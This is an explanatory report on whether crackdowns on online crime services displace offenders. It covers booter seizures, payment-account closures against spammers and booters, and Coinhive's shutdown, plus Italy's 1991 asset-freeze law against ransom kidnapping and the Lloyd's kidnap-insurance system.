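According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other places and methods they know, and what opportunities they have. Career criminals are more likely than casual ones to look for a new crime, and people who offend for money tend to look for something that pays about as well. A professional extortionist who is blocked is therefore more likely to turn to another crime than an occasional shoplifter is.

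Street offenders also tend to stay close to places they know, because an unfamiliar area means more effort and more risk. Criminologists call this "familiarity decay". It helps explain why a crackdown in one neighbourhood doesn't move the same number of burglaries to other parts of the city. Distance matters much less online. An extortionist can attack a company in another country from the same desk, with the same software. Displacement rates from street crime may therefore understate how often professional online offenders switch to new victims.

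Switching to a different crime is harder, because it still takes new skills and contacts. An AI model can provide some of the knowledge, but it can't easily provide accomplices the extortionist trusts. The Center notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to learn new methods, so crime may fall for a while before they adapt.

Online offenders may also overestimate the reach of a measure, which is one cause of diffusion in street crime. If the police trace ransom payments through one cryptocurrency exchange, extortionists may also distrust exchanges the police aren't watching.

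Little research exists on how these forces balance out. NSCR's *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) calls for more studies of warning banners (messages that tell computer users they may be breaking the law) and notes that other situational measures remain unexamined. Police takedowns of online crime services are a closer comparison than burglary or street patrols, because the offenders can move without traveling.

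## What happened when online crime services lost their websites or payment services?

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send an internet connection so much junk traffic that it drops offline. A customer buys a subscription and enters the target's address. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and unlimited use costs around $20 a month. Most targets are home connections and game servers. Players use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt exams at their schools.

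Police have seized booters' websites and PayPal has closed their accounts, so researchers can compare the two kinds of closure within one trade. Researchers have also followed spammers' shops that lost their banks, and websites that secretly used visitors' computers to earn cryptocurrency until the company that paid them shut down.

### Seizing the websites

On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. One booter had registered a spare address in June. Three days after the seizure, its new site was among the million most popular websites, and customers could log in with their old accounts.

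*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined attack traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Booters often bounce their traffic off "reflectors", which are other people's badly configured computers. The booter sends a reflector a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the reflector sends the victim a much larger reply. At the exchange, traffic to one type of reflector fell to 23% of its previous level in the 30 days after the seizure. But the study found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack. The reflectors were still online, and anyone else could use them.

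A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. In May 2023 the authorities seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had lost a site in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that buying attacks is illegal.

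In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed both rounds of seizures. They hosted the page that replaced each seized site, so they could count the people who tried to visit it. They combined these counts with estimates of traffic to other booters, attack records from two networks of decoy reflectors and from the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals that booters advertise on their sites. They also read 1,704 posts on a hacking forum and collected messages from 52 Telegram channels.

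| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost a site | 48 | 11 |
| Returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Did not return | 23 (48%) | 0 |
| Change in attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

The size of the December fall in attacks varies by data source. Attacks fell from about 80,000 to 40,000 a week in one network of decoys, but only from 55 million to 45 million in the booters' own totals. The police takedown may not have caused all of this fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four attack datasets also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the takedown's effect as an upper bound.

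The booters that returned had lost most of their customers, and their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of takedowns but did not take over the missing business after December. Small new booters made up the difference.

The May seizures probably achieved less because the operators who gave up easily had already quit. Most of those who lost a site in May had rebuilt one before. They had also become faster at it, with the median time between registering a new address and reopening falling from eight hours to two.

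### Did the booter operators turn to something worse?

Of the 23 booters that never returned, two announced that they were giving up. Their operators tried to sell their web addresses and software, or looked for freelance work. One message listed the programming languages its author knew and offered low prices for small projects. The other 21 disappeared without explanation, and nobody knows what their operators did next.

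Vu and colleagues could have detected a switch to other kinds of DDoS attack, because NETSCOUT also records attacks that don't use reflectors. One large group of these attacks fell from about 300,000 to 240,000 a week after the December seizures. The fall was not statistically significant, but a large shift to such attacks should have produced a rise. The researchers could not have detected operators moving into ransomware or bank fraud. The hacking forum they read has drifted towards fraud and scams, but that could have happened without the seizures. Kopp and colleagues measured only network traffic, so they could not have detected a move to other crimes either.

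This gap matters because the seizures produced little lasting benefit. If 48% of operators quit and nobody replaced them, then under the break-even rule the seizures would still reduce total harm even if 5% escalated, as long as their new crimes were less than about ten times as harmful as their old ones. But newcomers brought the number of attacks back to its old level within six weeks. After that, little benefit remained to outweigh any escalation, and a single operator who moved from knocking gamers offline to extorting hospitals could have made the outcome worse.

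More recent research also finds that closing a site rarely ends the trade. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) notes that criminal sites often re-form under other names. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that after the website MrDeepfakes closed, activity moved to other sites and kept growing. Some sellers may not need a new site, because they could fall back on another service they already offer. According to *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), 79% of the active vendors who advertise criminal internet services on Telegram sell more than one type. That research did not follow vendors through a takedown, so it does not show whether they switch.

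Discouraging customers may work better than removing sellers, at least for a while. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier campaign in which the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

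### Taking away the banks

Replacing a lost website costs an operator only a few dollars. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of a criminal business that is harder to replace. They studied spam emails that advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The spammers usually worked on commission for "affiliate programs", organisations that designed the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery.

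The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They then bought goods from shops the spam advertised and asked the bank that had issued their payment cards where the money went. The 76 purchases they could trace passed through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

A shop could buy a new web address for less than a dollar, but the researchers found no payment provider that would open an account in under five days. Few banks accepted such risky customers. Those that did held back part of a shop's income for months to cover refunds, and the shop could lose this money if the bank closed its account. Over the next four months, many programs stayed with the same bank. Others switched, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the researchers.

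Levchenko and colleagues suggested that Western banks should refuse to pay the few banks that served spammers. Brand owners soon took a similar approach. They bought goods from the shops and reported the shops to card networks such as Visa, which traced each shop's bank and told it to act or face a fine. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software, and completed 429 purchases over about two years.

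When a program stopped using a payment account, the researchers checked what happened to their next purchases from that program. The table compares accounts with and without a complaint against them.

| What happened next | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
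| Moved to a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly forced programs to change banks, but there is much less evidence that they forced programs to close. Sellers of medicines were no more likely to stop taking the researchers' orders after a complaint than without one. Sellers of pirated software were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but this is based on six accounts. A failed purchase also doesn't prove that a shop had closed, because some shops refused orders they suspected came from investigators.

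Messages between the sellers suggest that the software trade did collapse. In November 2011 a program called OEMPay told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum user later announced that all such programs had shut, but two had kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and selling pirated software from other brands. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because a major software company targeted every program and pursued each new account the programs opened. The complaints against sellers of medicines were less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable.

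Changing banks could still be expensive. Some programs risked losing more than $1 million that their old bank had held back. Precautions against investigators also drove away real customers. After one program began asking new customers for photo identification, a member complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

### How the sellers adapted

Sellers who stayed open became more deceptive. Card networks give each type of business a code, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the medicine purchases carried a correct one. Two years later, nearly 70% of the most recent purchases carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One seller of pirated software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some programs tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, but those that sold software this way had little success.

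This is tactical displacement. The sellers were now deceiving banks in addition to breaking the same laws as before, but this did not obviously make a sale more harmful to the customer. Other changes may have made the business slightly less illegal. For example, some shops replaced Viagra with a generic version, so that the trademark owner had no grounds for a complaint.

The spammers themselves are harder to trace. Many sent their emails from botnets, networks of hacked computers that can also spread malware or steal passwords. If spammers who lost their commissions used botnets for those crimes instead, McCoy and colleagues would not have noticed, because they were buying medicines and software from shops.

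### Booters without PayPal

In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) tested the effect of shutting down booters' PayPal accounts. They monitored the payment pages of 60 booters for about six weeks in spring 2014. They then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which froze the accounts and any money in them. The analysis covers 23 booters that could accept PayPal for at least half of the monitoring period.

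Seven of the 23 booters closed. The other 16 stayed open, and most of them switched to Bitcoin or another payment method. The share of time that PayPal was unavailable at these booters rose from 20% before the campaign to 63%, and the average life of their PayPal accounts fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. One booter kept going by using 22 accounts. Some hid their web address from PayPal or asked customers to request payment details by message, which made the accounts harder to find but also put off customers who wanted to buy an attack immediately.

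Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal at the time. The researchers examined data from Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only Bitcoin. Fewer than 2% of its registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity. But 42 of its 225 support requests mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal. Many booters also kept opening PayPal accounts after losing the money in earlier ones, which suggests that Bitcoin earned them less.

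Seven booters, 30% of the sample, closed after the payment campaign began, while 48% of the booters seized in December 2022 failed to return. This does not prove that seizing websites works better, because the seizures came with arrests, took place eight years later, and targeted the largest booters. Karami and colleagues also left out any booter that stopped using PayPal as soon as the campaign began, so they may have missed some closures. They had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway.

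The researchers also did not measure how many attacks took place after the accounts closed. Fewer paying customers should mean fewer attacks, but customers of a closed booter could have subscribed to one that still took PayPal or accepted Bitcoin. The researchers monitored the booters' websites and read their advertisements and complaints on forums, so they could see when a booter changed its payment method. They had no systematic way to find out whether the people behind the seven closed booters took up another crime.

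PayPal closed more booter accounts in 2017. According to Vu and colleagues, this cut the booters' income and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. Most of the trade has since moved out of PayPal's reach, so the same measure would achieve less today. The market also survived the closures, and the 48 booters seized in 2022 were only about half of those operating.

### When Coinhive closed

Coinhive was a business that paid websites for using their visitors' computers. A website added a short piece of Coinhive's code to its pages. While somebody had a page open, their computer "mined" a cryptocurrency called Monero, earning coins by performing calculations. Coinhive kept 30% of the earnings, according to *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018), and the rest went to whoever had installed the code.

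Coinhive was legal, but many people used it without asking visitors, and attackers planted its code on other people's websites, a practice known as cryptojacking. Cryptojacking slows the victim's computer and uses electricity, but it doesn't destroy files or expose private information. Coinhive was both the criminals' tool and their source of income, so they lost more when it closed than they would have by losing a website or a PayPal account.

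Some users had started to leave Coinhive before it closed. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) reports that when companies began blocking Coinhive, some of its users seem to have moved to lesser-known services that did the same thing. Others hosted the code on their own servers, probably to hide it from blocking software.

Coinhive shut down in March 2019. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (2020) re-examined 2,770 websites that had been mining before then and found that 99% had stopped. The researchers also searched for mining code still in use, found 632 cryptojacking websites, and concluded that the practice had survived.

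Coinhive's code stopped earning money when the company turned off its servers, and a website would continue mining only if somebody installed a replacement. Some of the people who didn't install one may have forgotten that the code was there, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that 99% of the people responsible decided to quit crime.

Mining had also become less profitable. According to *SoK: Cryptojacking Malware* (2021), Coinhive's owners closed it because the price of Monero had fallen sharply and the business no longer made money. A rival service would have paid less than Coinhive once did, so users had less reason to switch. If police had closed Coinhive while Monero's price was high, more users might have looked for a replacement.

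None of this research shows whether anyone moved to a more harmful crime. An attacker who could plant mining code on a shop's website could have planted code that steals customers' card numbers instead. The follow-up study used a detector designed to find mining, so it would have counted such a website among the 99% that had stopped.

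## Did freezing families' assets end ransom kidnapping in Italy?

In 1991 Italy passed a law to stop families from paying ransoms. Kidnappers had seized hundreds of people since the late 1960s, and Montalbano's *Ransom Kidnapping* (2016) argues that the crime had become an industry for the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south. Ransom kidnapping had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s, but most of the decline happened before the law was passed. A 2009 account by Wright, which Detotto and colleagues cite, nevertheless credits policy reforms.

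### What the law required

Law 82 of 1991 confirmed an emergency decree that the government had issued in January, and the Corte Suprema di Cassazione's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991) gives the combined text. After a kidnapping, the prosecutor must request a freeze on the assets of the hostage, the hostage's spouse and any relatives or in-laws who live with them, and the judge must order it. The judge may also freeze other people's assets if there is good reason to think those assets will go towards the ransom. The family can still live in its house and run its business, and the judge can approve particular transactions. A freeze lasts up to a year, can be renewed, and ends when the hostage is free.

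Magistrates could already freeze a family's assets before 1991, but each decided case by case. According to *Ordinanza 7/1994* (1994), a ruling by Italy's constitutional court, one of the main purposes of the 1991 decree was to end these differences. Its underlying aim was to prevent kidnapping or make it unprofitable.

The law also banned ransom insurance and made any such contract void. An Italian who insures against a ransom for a kidnapping in Italy faces one to three years in prison, even if they buy the policy abroad. This excluded the insurers who help control ransoms in other countries.

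The law does not ban all ransom payments. Anyone who helps get a ransom to the kidnappers commits an offence, unless they do it for a close relative. Failing to report a kidnapping can lead to up to three years in prison, but close relatives are exempt from punishment. A father who secretly raised a ransom for his daughter would therefore commit no offence under these provisions, although a friend who knowingly helped him might. The police can also arrange a controlled payment to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers.

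### Most of the decline came first

Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, built a database of ransom kidnappings throughout Italy from interior ministry records and published case histories. It covers 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year.

The law was in force for almost four years of the second period, but those years can't explain the difference. Even if all 102 kidnappings in that period had happened before 1991, the average from 1985 to 1990 would have been 17 a year, nearly two-thirds lower than in the previous period. The law can have contributed only to the last part of the decline. That part was still important, because the database has just nine kidnappings after 1995.

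The timing in Sardinia fits better with the law having worked. Sardinian bandits had kidnapped people for centuries, and Barbieri and Mete found that the number of kidnappings by Sardinians was fairly steady while the number by Calabrians rose and fell sharply. Detotto and colleagues collected data on 134 people who survived being kidnapped on the island between 1960 and 2010. Their percentages for each decade work out at about 38 victims in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and three in the 2000s. This drop coincided with the law, but also with changes in policing and the Sardinian economy, and nobody has compared the island with a similar place that had no such law.

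Asset freezes could have discouraged kidnappers even before they became compulsory, because some magistrates were already using them during the 1980s. Testing this would require a count of how often magistrates froze assets, which the national database doesn't include. The timing is therefore evidence against the 1991 law as the main cause, but weaker evidence against freezing itself.

### Policing, politics and drugs

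Barbieri and Mete call the law "a weak explanatory factor". They give more weight to policing and politics, and some to the drug trade.

Police had become better at handling kidnappings by the late 1980s. They had learned from hundreds of earlier cases, could identify kidnappers more easily when they made contact, and eventually got help from American satellites. Kidnapping had also become the business of a few families in the Locride, an area of Calabria. These families were more professional than the gangs of the 1970s and made larger profits, but the police had fewer groups to watch.

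Penalties also became harsher, and the government withdrew prison privileges from kidnappers who refused to cooperate with investigators. At Luino, in the north, officers killed four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete take this as a sign that the state would no longer tolerate the crime.

Their political explanation begins with competition between private television channels and the state broadcaster, which led both to present kidnappings as emotional dramas. In 1989 Angela Montagna, whose son Cesare Casella was a hostage, chained herself up in the main square of Locri and asked the mothers of the region for help. That June, 42 Calabrian mayors resigned in protest at the government's failure to defeat the mafia. The governing Christian Democrats feared losing votes to new parties such as the Northern League, so they had a strong reason to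 end kidnappings that earlier governments had merely managed.

This account fits the last few years of the kidnapping era much better than the main decline. The protests, the shootings at Luino and most of the television campaigns came after kidnappings had already fallen steeply. The growth of the drug trade and the gradual improvement in policing fit the main decline better, although the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

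Barbieri and Mete also raise the possibility that the law followed the decline instead of causing it. They suspect that the interior ministry had paid informers and go-betweens to free hostages, and that it kept these contacts until the 'Ndrangheta was already abandoning kidnapping. They think the government could not risk ending the contacts earlier, because letting a well-known hostage die would have lost it too many votes. This remains a hypothesis, since records of secret payments will probably never become public.

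### Was the move into cocaine displacement?

From the late 1970s, the 'Ndrangheta increasingly specialised in international drug trafficking, especially cocaine. Drugs earned more than kidnapping and carried less risk. If the law had pushed the gangs into this trade, this would be offence displacement, and the harm from the extra cocaine would have to be weighed against the hostages saved.

The law is unlikely to have displaced kidnappers into the drug trade, because the gangs started moving into drugs more than ten years earlier, when kidnapping was close to its peak. If they moved because drugs were a better business, that was not displacement. Better policing may have displaced some kidnappers into drugs during the 1980s, but the database can't show how many, because it counts kidnappings and does not follow individual kidnappers' careers.

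Kidnapping also helped fund the drug trade. Several historians cited by Barbieri and Mete argue that the 'Ndrangheta invested its ransoms in building firms and equipment, won public works contracts, and used the combined earnings to enter international trafficking. Some gangs also used kidnappings to draw police away from places where the gangs were moving drugs. An effective payment ban in the early 1970s might have reduced both crimes, a diffusion of benefits, because the gangs would have had less money to invest in cocaine.

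By 1991 this opportunity had probably passed, since the gangs had other sources of income. But some kidnappers may have carried on because they had no other income. Barbieri and Mete suggest that the last kidnappers included people who had not yet earned enough and had nothing else planned.

### Why hostages spent longer in captivity

Kidnappers held hostages for an average of 49 days in the 1970s, 99 days in the 1980s and 74 days in the 1990s. The doubling in the 1980s came before the law that froze families' assets, as did the fall in the number of kidnappings. The doubling looks like escalation because longer captivity does more harm.

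The Casella kidnapping was one of the longest. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia, in northern Italy, in January 1988 and took him to the Aspromonte mountains in Calabria. They first demanded 8 billion lire, about €8 million in 2021 money, then lowered the demand to 1 billion, which his family paid in August. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and demanded another 2 billion, then raised that to 5 billion by the following June.

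After the first payment, Vincenzo Calia, the magistrate in charge, used his discretion to freeze the relatives' bank accounts. The kidnappers stopped communicating for a long time, and attempts to pay a second ransom failed. On Christmas Eve 1989, the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, drove to a ransom handover in an armoured copy of the agreed car. They set off sirens and flares, exchanged fire with three kidnappers and captured one. Casella escaped five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

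The freeze did not persuade these kidnappers to give up quickly. It may have prolonged the case, because they had already collected a billion lire and had reason to think the family could find more. But something other than Calia's decision was making captivities longer. The kidnappers had kept Casella after receiving the ransom they asked for, before any accounts were frozen. Another gang seized Carlo Celadon a week after Casella's kidnapping and held him for 831 days.

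The average captivity may have lengthened because amateurs left and a few professional families remained, not because those families changed their behavior. A professional gang has hiding places and guards, so it can wait longer. However, Barbieri and Mete found that captivities lengthened dramatically among 'Ndrangheta gangs that took hostages outside Calabria in the late 1980s, and they interpret this as a change of strategy. They describe a trial of strength in which the kidnappers knew how much a famous hostage's life mattered to a weak government.

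Kidnappings fell by 78% between 1974–84 and 1985–94, which outweighed the longer captivities. Even if the average captivity had doubled, the total days hostages spent in captivity would still have fallen by more than half.

### Sardinia after the law

Detotto and colleagues tested whether the law itself changed how long kidnappers held their hostages. The 134 surviving victims in their data were held for between one and 325 days, with an average of 57. After 1991, some kidnappings were "express kidnappings" that lasted a few days at most, while the rest lasted about 200 days on average.

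An asset freeze could lead some kidnappers to a milder form of the crime and others to escalate. Kidnappers who expect a freeze have a reason to finish before the authorities act, for example by forcing the victim to withdraw cash from a machine and then releasing them. If they miss this chance, the family may have to collect the ransom secretly from friends, which takes longer.

To estimate the law's effect, the researchers calculated hazard ratios, which compare how likely a captivity is to end on any given day with and without some factor, such as the law. A ratio of 2 means the captivity is twice as likely to end that day, so hostages go free sooner, while a ratio below 1 means they are held longer.

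| Test of the law's effect | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of captivity, basic model | Hazard ratio 1.11 | No detectable effect |
| Length of captivity, allowing for a long-term rise | Hazard ratio 3.07 | Shorter captivities than the trend would predict |
| Chance that a kidnapping lasts four days or fewer | 6.54 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | Too small to interpret |

The basic model's estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is consistent with ratios from about 0.5 to 2.4, so the law could have made captivities much longer or much shorter.

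The second model gives a statistically significant result, but only because it includes a time trend. Captivities in Sardinia had been getting longer for decades, and the model assumes that without the law they would have kept lengthening at the same rate. Compared with that projection, hostages appear to have gone free much sooner. If the trend would have levelled off anyway, some or all of this effect disappears. The range is wide here too, from about 1.2 to 8.

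The researchers conclude from the third test that the law made express kidnappings more common. But the change in probability they estimate has 47 zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for anyone to notice. Their table marks the result as highly significant, even though the standard error is about 70 times larger than the estimate. Such numbers often appear when a statistical model has failed, for instance because the other variables predict the outcome almost perfectly.

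All three tests depend on about 17 victims from the years after the law. The data also leave out unreported kidnappings, and express kidnappings are probably the easiest to hide. A family that pays within a day may never go to the police, particularly if doing so means losing access to its money. Express kidnappings could therefore have increased more than the records show, or they could have been just as common before 1991. *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2014), the published version of the study, concludes only that policies against kidnapping have "mixed effects" on how long kidnappings last.

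The same data include better evidence of what happens when money is hard to reach. Hostages from families of managers and business owners were less than half as likely to go free on any given day as those from families of self-employed professionals, such as doctors. The researchers had predicted this because a business owner's wealth is often tied up in property or a company, which takes time to sell. The comparison uses all fifty years of data, so it doesn't depend on the few cases after 1991. It supports the concern that delaying payment without preventing it will keep hostages captive longer.

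### Did more hostages die?

The Sardinian study excludes 28 hostages who died, about one in six of the people in completed kidnappings, because the researchers couldn't tell when each captivity had ended. If the law led kidnappers to kill hostages whose families could not pay, the study would not show it.

Freezing a family's assets could plausibly put the hostage in more danger. In a parliamentary hearing published by the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, a speaker repeated a lawyer's comparison of a hostage to a banker's draft. Kidnappers have to treat the hostage well, especially in long cases, because the draft must remain "spendable". Kidnappers in Sardinia held Giuseppe Vinci for ten months and Silvia Melis for nine, both under the 1991 law. A hostage whose family truly could not pay would lose this protection.

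The national figures do not show that freezing assets made kidnapping more dangerous for hostages. Barbieri and Mete recorded 79 deaths in 654 kidnappings between 1972 and 2012, or 12%. The death rate did not change much over time, apart from a brief spike in 1989, two years before the law. But kidnappings were so rare by the mid-1990s that one or two deaths would have changed the rate considerably, so a small increase in the danger to each hostage could have gone unnoticed.

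Changes in prison sentences provide better evidence that policy can lead to hostages' deaths. *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2013) examined kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2012. Deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and this increase reversed after it later raised the penalty for murder. This is what marginal deterrence predicts, since a kidnapper has less to lose by killing the hostage when the penalties for kidnapping and murder are closer together.

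The reversal makes the result more convincing than a single rise would, because another explanation would have to account for both changes. But the result depends on few deaths, roughly 28 over half a century if the cases are largely the same as in the study of captivity. Detotto and colleagues' 2015 version of the paper describes the data as covering Italy, yet the national death rate that Barbieri and Mete report has no similar pattern.

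The finding also concerns penalties, while the 1991 law mainly targeted payment. A longer sentence for kidnapping reduces the extra punishment for killing the hostage, whether or not the family pays. An asset freeze doesn't change that extra punishment but reduces what the kidnapper can earn. Because the two measures can endanger hostages for different reasons, a rise in deaths after one is not evidence about the other.

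The 1991 law contained a provision that could protect hostages. A kidnapper who broke with the gang and gave exceptionally valuable help could have an already reduced sentence cut by up to another third. Judges were to consider how this help affected the length of the captivity and the hostage's safety. This gave gang members a reason to get the hostage out alive even if no one paid a ransom.

### Ransoms paid despite the freeze

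Families, friends and perhaps the state continued to pay ransoms. In the best-known case, Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days in 1997 and 1998. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they cut off part of both his ears and demanded 10 billion lire, then worth £3.4 million. They received 5 billion, although the law was meant to stop the family from paying.

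The case shows that kidnappers could still be brutal and get paid under the law, but it doesn't show that the law caused the mutilation. Kidnappers cut off one of Paul Getty's ears after seizing him, the grandson of an American oil magnate, in Rome in 1973, when no compulsory freeze existed. A freeze might make mutilation more useful to kidnappers, since a family that can't use its own money has to persuade other people to help. Testing this would require comparing how often kidnappers mutilated hostages before and after 1991, which neither the national nor the Sardinian study does.

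Some of the ransom money may have come from the authorities. In a debate in Italy's Chamber of Deputies, one member accused the state of freezing families' assets while secretly bargaining with the kidnappers of Soffiantini, Melis and another hostage, Sgarella. The accusation was a political attack and proves little by itself, but Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991. They found more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, which they say may be because the state found it harder to hide its secret funds from the press.

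Another way around the law was to pay after the hostage was released. In 1992 a judge in Reggio Calabria, deciding whether to unfreeze a former hostage's assets, suspected that the victim had promised to pay the kidnappers once free. The judge complained that the law required the freeze to end as soon as the hostage was released. Italy's Constitutional Court replied that judges could use an ordinary seizure order in such cases, but unlike the automatic freeze, this required them to find specific grounds. Kidnappers would accept such a promise only if they expected the victim to keep it, perhaps out of fear of another kidnapping.

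Seven years after the asset-freeze law, a group of senators proposed new rules in the Senato della Repubblica's *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione* (1998), arguing that kidnappers had changed how they prepared, carried out and ended their crimes. The Soffiantini case had shown that a gang could still collect billions of lire, yet kidnapping continued to disappear. If kidnappers could get around the freeze, it probably wasn't the main reason they stopped.

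## Is it better to refuse ransoms or to control them through insurance?

Italy banned ransom insurance in the same law that froze families' assets. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where competing underwriters cover unusual risks, instead reimburse clients who pay criminal kidnappers. They try to keep ransoms so small, and payment so slow, that kidnapping is hardly worth the effort. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London who interviewed many people in this business, argues that this system protects hostages better than governments do.

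Kidnap insurance could easily make the crime worse. Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) points out that kidnappers might target insured people and demand more for them. Clients might also take more risks because the insurer will cover the cost. Insurers have to prevent both, since they lose money if kidnappings become common or ransoms rise.

### How kidnap insurance works

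The insurer first tries to prevent kidnappings. It can refuse to cover a foolish trip, and it connects clients with security consultants. Shortland (2019) explains in *Held to ransom* that where the state is weak, a chief, militia or rebel group can usually protect visitors. Consultants know who holds power locally and steer clients towards suitable hotels, guards and drivers. They advise many companies, so they can take a lot of business away from a protector who turns to kidnapping.

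With insurance, local armed groups earn a steady income from visitors instead of an occasional ransom, so they have something to lose by taking hostages. Insurers preserve marginal deterrence by keeping an option milder than kidnapping profitable, although some of the money still reaches armed groups.

The insurer and client also keep the policy secret, and normally only the client's board knows about it. In The International Risk Podcast's *Episode 53* (2021), Shortland says that insured people who tell their kidnappers about the policy invalidate it. This secrecy makes it hard for kidnappers to pick out insured employees.

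If a kidnapping happens anyway, the insurer calls in a crisis responder, a professional who guides the negotiations. The responder prefers to have the family talk to the kidnappers, who expect less money from a family than from a multinational company. The family starts with a low offer and raises it by smaller and smaller amounts, which suggests that its money is running out. It never offers more in response to a threat, because kidnappers who profit from one threat will make a worse one.

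Conversable Economist quotes an account in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for the owner of a Mexican company and threatened to mutilate him. The responder knew that similar cases in the area had settled for around $100,000, and told the family that they had not yet received an ear. The hostage's brother offered $40,000 and gradually raised the offer. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her rings to bring it to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. In Yemen, kidnappers demanded $500,000 for an aid worker but released the hostage after 36 days in exchange for a generator for a local sheikh's village.

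The family or company has to raise the ransom itself, and the insurer reimburses it afterwards. This makes it more believable that the family is short of cash. The responder also arranges the delivery, which can easily go wrong because the courier may be carrying a hundred times their annual salary.

Finally, the insurers discipline one another. About 20 groups of underwriters compete to sell kidnap insurance, but all of it is written or reinsured at Lloyd's. An underwriter who quickly agreed to a large ransom would help one client but raise the price for everyone else's clients. Shortland's paper *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) describes Lloyd's as a club whose members use standard contracts, follow the same negotiating procedure and share information about cases. They can shut out an underwriter who lies or leaks information.

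The shared information also helps with the commitment problem. A family deals with a gang only once, so it cannot punish the gang for taking the ransom and keeping the hostage. Insurers see many cases and remember which gangs keep their word. If a gang always kills its hostages, nobody has a reason to bargain with it, and the authorities might as well send in special forces.

### What the survival figures show

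Shortland told The International Risk Podcast that 97.5% of insured hostages come back alive, most of them after a ransom. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably released hostages within a week for about $10,000. The insurers' ideal ransom only just covers the kidnappers' costs, so the average kidnapper would earn as much driving a taxi.

The survival rate doesn't prove that insurance saves lives. Insured hostages often work for organisations that can afford good security, and underwriters turn away the most reckless trips. Insurers also can't reimburse ransoms to terrorists, so many of the most dangerous kidnappers are missing from their cases. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured hostages held by the same gangs. Security advice may also push kidnappers towards people without insurance, such as local families, whose cases wouldn't appear in the insurers' records.

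### Somali pirates

Somali pirates tested the system on a much larger scale. The World Bank, Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that pirates off the Horn of Africa collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms from 2005 to 2012. Insurance evidently didn't keep ransoms low enough to stop the business from growing. Individual pirates earned less than these totals suggest, because they had to pay militias for protection, donate to local politicians and distribute food to win over coastal communities. Shortland reckons a $1 million ransom may have to be split among 150 people, or less than $7,000 each.

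Somali pirates ran an orderly trade. King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026) describes how they kept ships worth millions of dollars in plain view of the coast and negotiated for many months, occasionally years. Once the owner paid, the pirates usually released the ship and crew. Like kidnappers in Italy, they had a commercial reason to limit violence.

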